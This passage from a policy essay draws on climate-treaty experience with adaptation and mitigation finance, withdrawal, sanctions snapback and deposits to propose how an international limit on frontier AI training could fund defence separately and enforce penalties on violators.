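A simplified model with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a country that emits e gains ae − e²/2, and suffers damage of γP²/2, where P is the world's total emissions and a is a constant. The number γ measures how much damage remains after adaptation, so better adaptation makes it smaller. If other countries emit S in total, the country does best by emitting

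e = (a − γS)/(1 + γ)

When the others cut their emissions by 10 units, this country raises its own by 10γ/(1 + γ), because each extra unit now does less damage. With γ = 1, it adds 5 units and cancels half of their cut. If better adaptation lowers γ to 0.25, it adds only 2. Better adaptation therefore makes staying outside the treaty less advantageous relative to joining.

However, every country also emits more. With two countries, a = 10 and no treaty, total emissions are 6.7 when γ = 1 and 13.3 when γ = 0.25. Adaptation can therefore make a treaty easier to join while giving its members less reason to set strict targets. A training limit might follow the same pattern, with more countries signing a looser cap.

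The comparison with climate policy has an important weakness. A country that ignores a climate treaty saves money, and its emissions do each other country only a little harm. A government that trains a prohibited model may want an advantage over its rivals. That advantage is larger if the rivals have all stopped training such models, and defence only partly reduces it.

Psychologists have tested whether hearing about adaptation makes people less willing to support mitigation. In 2014, Laurel Evans, Taciano Milfont and Judy Lawrence reported the opposite effect in *Considering local adaptation increases willingness to mitigate*. The next year, Amanda Carrico and colleagues gave Americans information about adaptation and found little sign that it lowered their support for cutting emissions. Jan Urban and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 from a study in four countries.

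These studies mostly measured what people said soon after reading a short text. In 2016, Christine Merk and colleagues tested something closer to real behaviour. They told some Germans about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, then let people spend money on offsetting their emissions. Those who had heard about the proposal did not offset less than those who had not.

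The results make it less likely that a defence plan would turn voters against a training limit. One plausible reason is that preparing for a danger makes it seem real. But the results are only weak evidence about governments, which have to divide a budget, face lobbying and can see what enforcement costs. In the earlier model, moral hazard came from a finance ministry comparing defence with enforcement, and nobody has tested this experimentally with finance ministries.

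Adaptation hasn't pushed mitigation aside in climate budgets. According to the OECD, developing countries received $115.9 billion in climate finance from richer ones in 2022, of which $32.4 billion was for adaptation. The 2015 Paris Agreement also treats the two as separate goals, so a country can't meet its duty to cut emissions by building sea walls.

### Terms that would protect enforcement

An agreement on AI training could copy that separation. Each party would pay the inspectorate a fixed contribution, which it could not reduce by spending more on defence at home. Defence would need its own source of money. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, financed an adaptation fund partly by taking 2 percent of the carbon credits from certain projects. A small levy on advanced chips could fund defence in a similar way, and its income would rise as the world accumulated computing power.

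Domestic law can make these promises last longer. During the 1999 debate, Senator Joseph Biden pointed out that conditions attached to ratification bind later presidents, while a president's statement of policy doesn't. A legislature could approve a training limit on condition that the government funds inspections and defences and reports on both every year.

Penalties should be set before anyone breaks the limit, because governments hesitate once they face a real violator. Daley proposes graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or losing access to the other party's market. He also warns that discovering a training run after the model has been trained and copied gives "information, not a warning", so some penalties have to work on a violator who already has the model.

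The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran prevented permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing the return of UN sanctions. If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025, and the sanctions formally returned that September, although Russia and China rejected the move. MIRI's draft lets the United States or China block action against itself, and would be stronger with a rule of this kind.

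A fixed penalty can fail if the violator leaves the agreement. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a country that missed its target had to make up the excess emissions in the next period, plus 30 percent. Canada was far over its target and withdrew in 2011, before the penalty could apply. An agreement on AI would need a rule that leaving doesn't cancel penalties for earlier violations, and a way to collect them.

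Charging the violator for defence would spare its victims part of the cost. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council made Iraq liable for the cost of eliminating its banned weapons. A separate UN commission took a share of Iraq's oil revenue and paid $52.4 billion to victims of its invasion of Kuwait. But Iraq had lost a war, and a great power that broke a training limit wouldn't pay so easily. When states adopted the Paris Agreement, they also decided that its provision on loss and damage gives no basis for liability or compensation.

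Deposits would be easier to collect. Each party could place money or chips under other parties' control before the agreement took effect, and lose them after a proven violation. By the calculation above, a deposit worth 11 percent of the expected gain would be enough if violators were caught 90 percent of the time and always lost the deposit. If the model could bring its owner lasting dominance over other countries, no realistic deposit would be large enough.

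Victims of an attack should receive help based on the harm they have suffered, even if the attacker stays unknown for months. The Chemical Weapons Convention's approach suits such cases because a country can ask for help and a majority decides within days. Penalties would still require proof of a violation. If help required it too, a violator's ally could delay the supply of vaccines by disputing who was responsible.

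Finally, better defences should not raise the cap automatically. Finke found that none of the treaties in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* sets specific criteria for ending it, so there is little precedent for a limit that loosens automatically once a test is passed. Under the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, expert panels review the evidence at least every four years, and the members then decide whether to adjust the limits, which they have repeatedly tightened. For AI, the parties could review their defences on a similar schedule and vote separately on raising the cap, provided inspectors could still enforce the new one.
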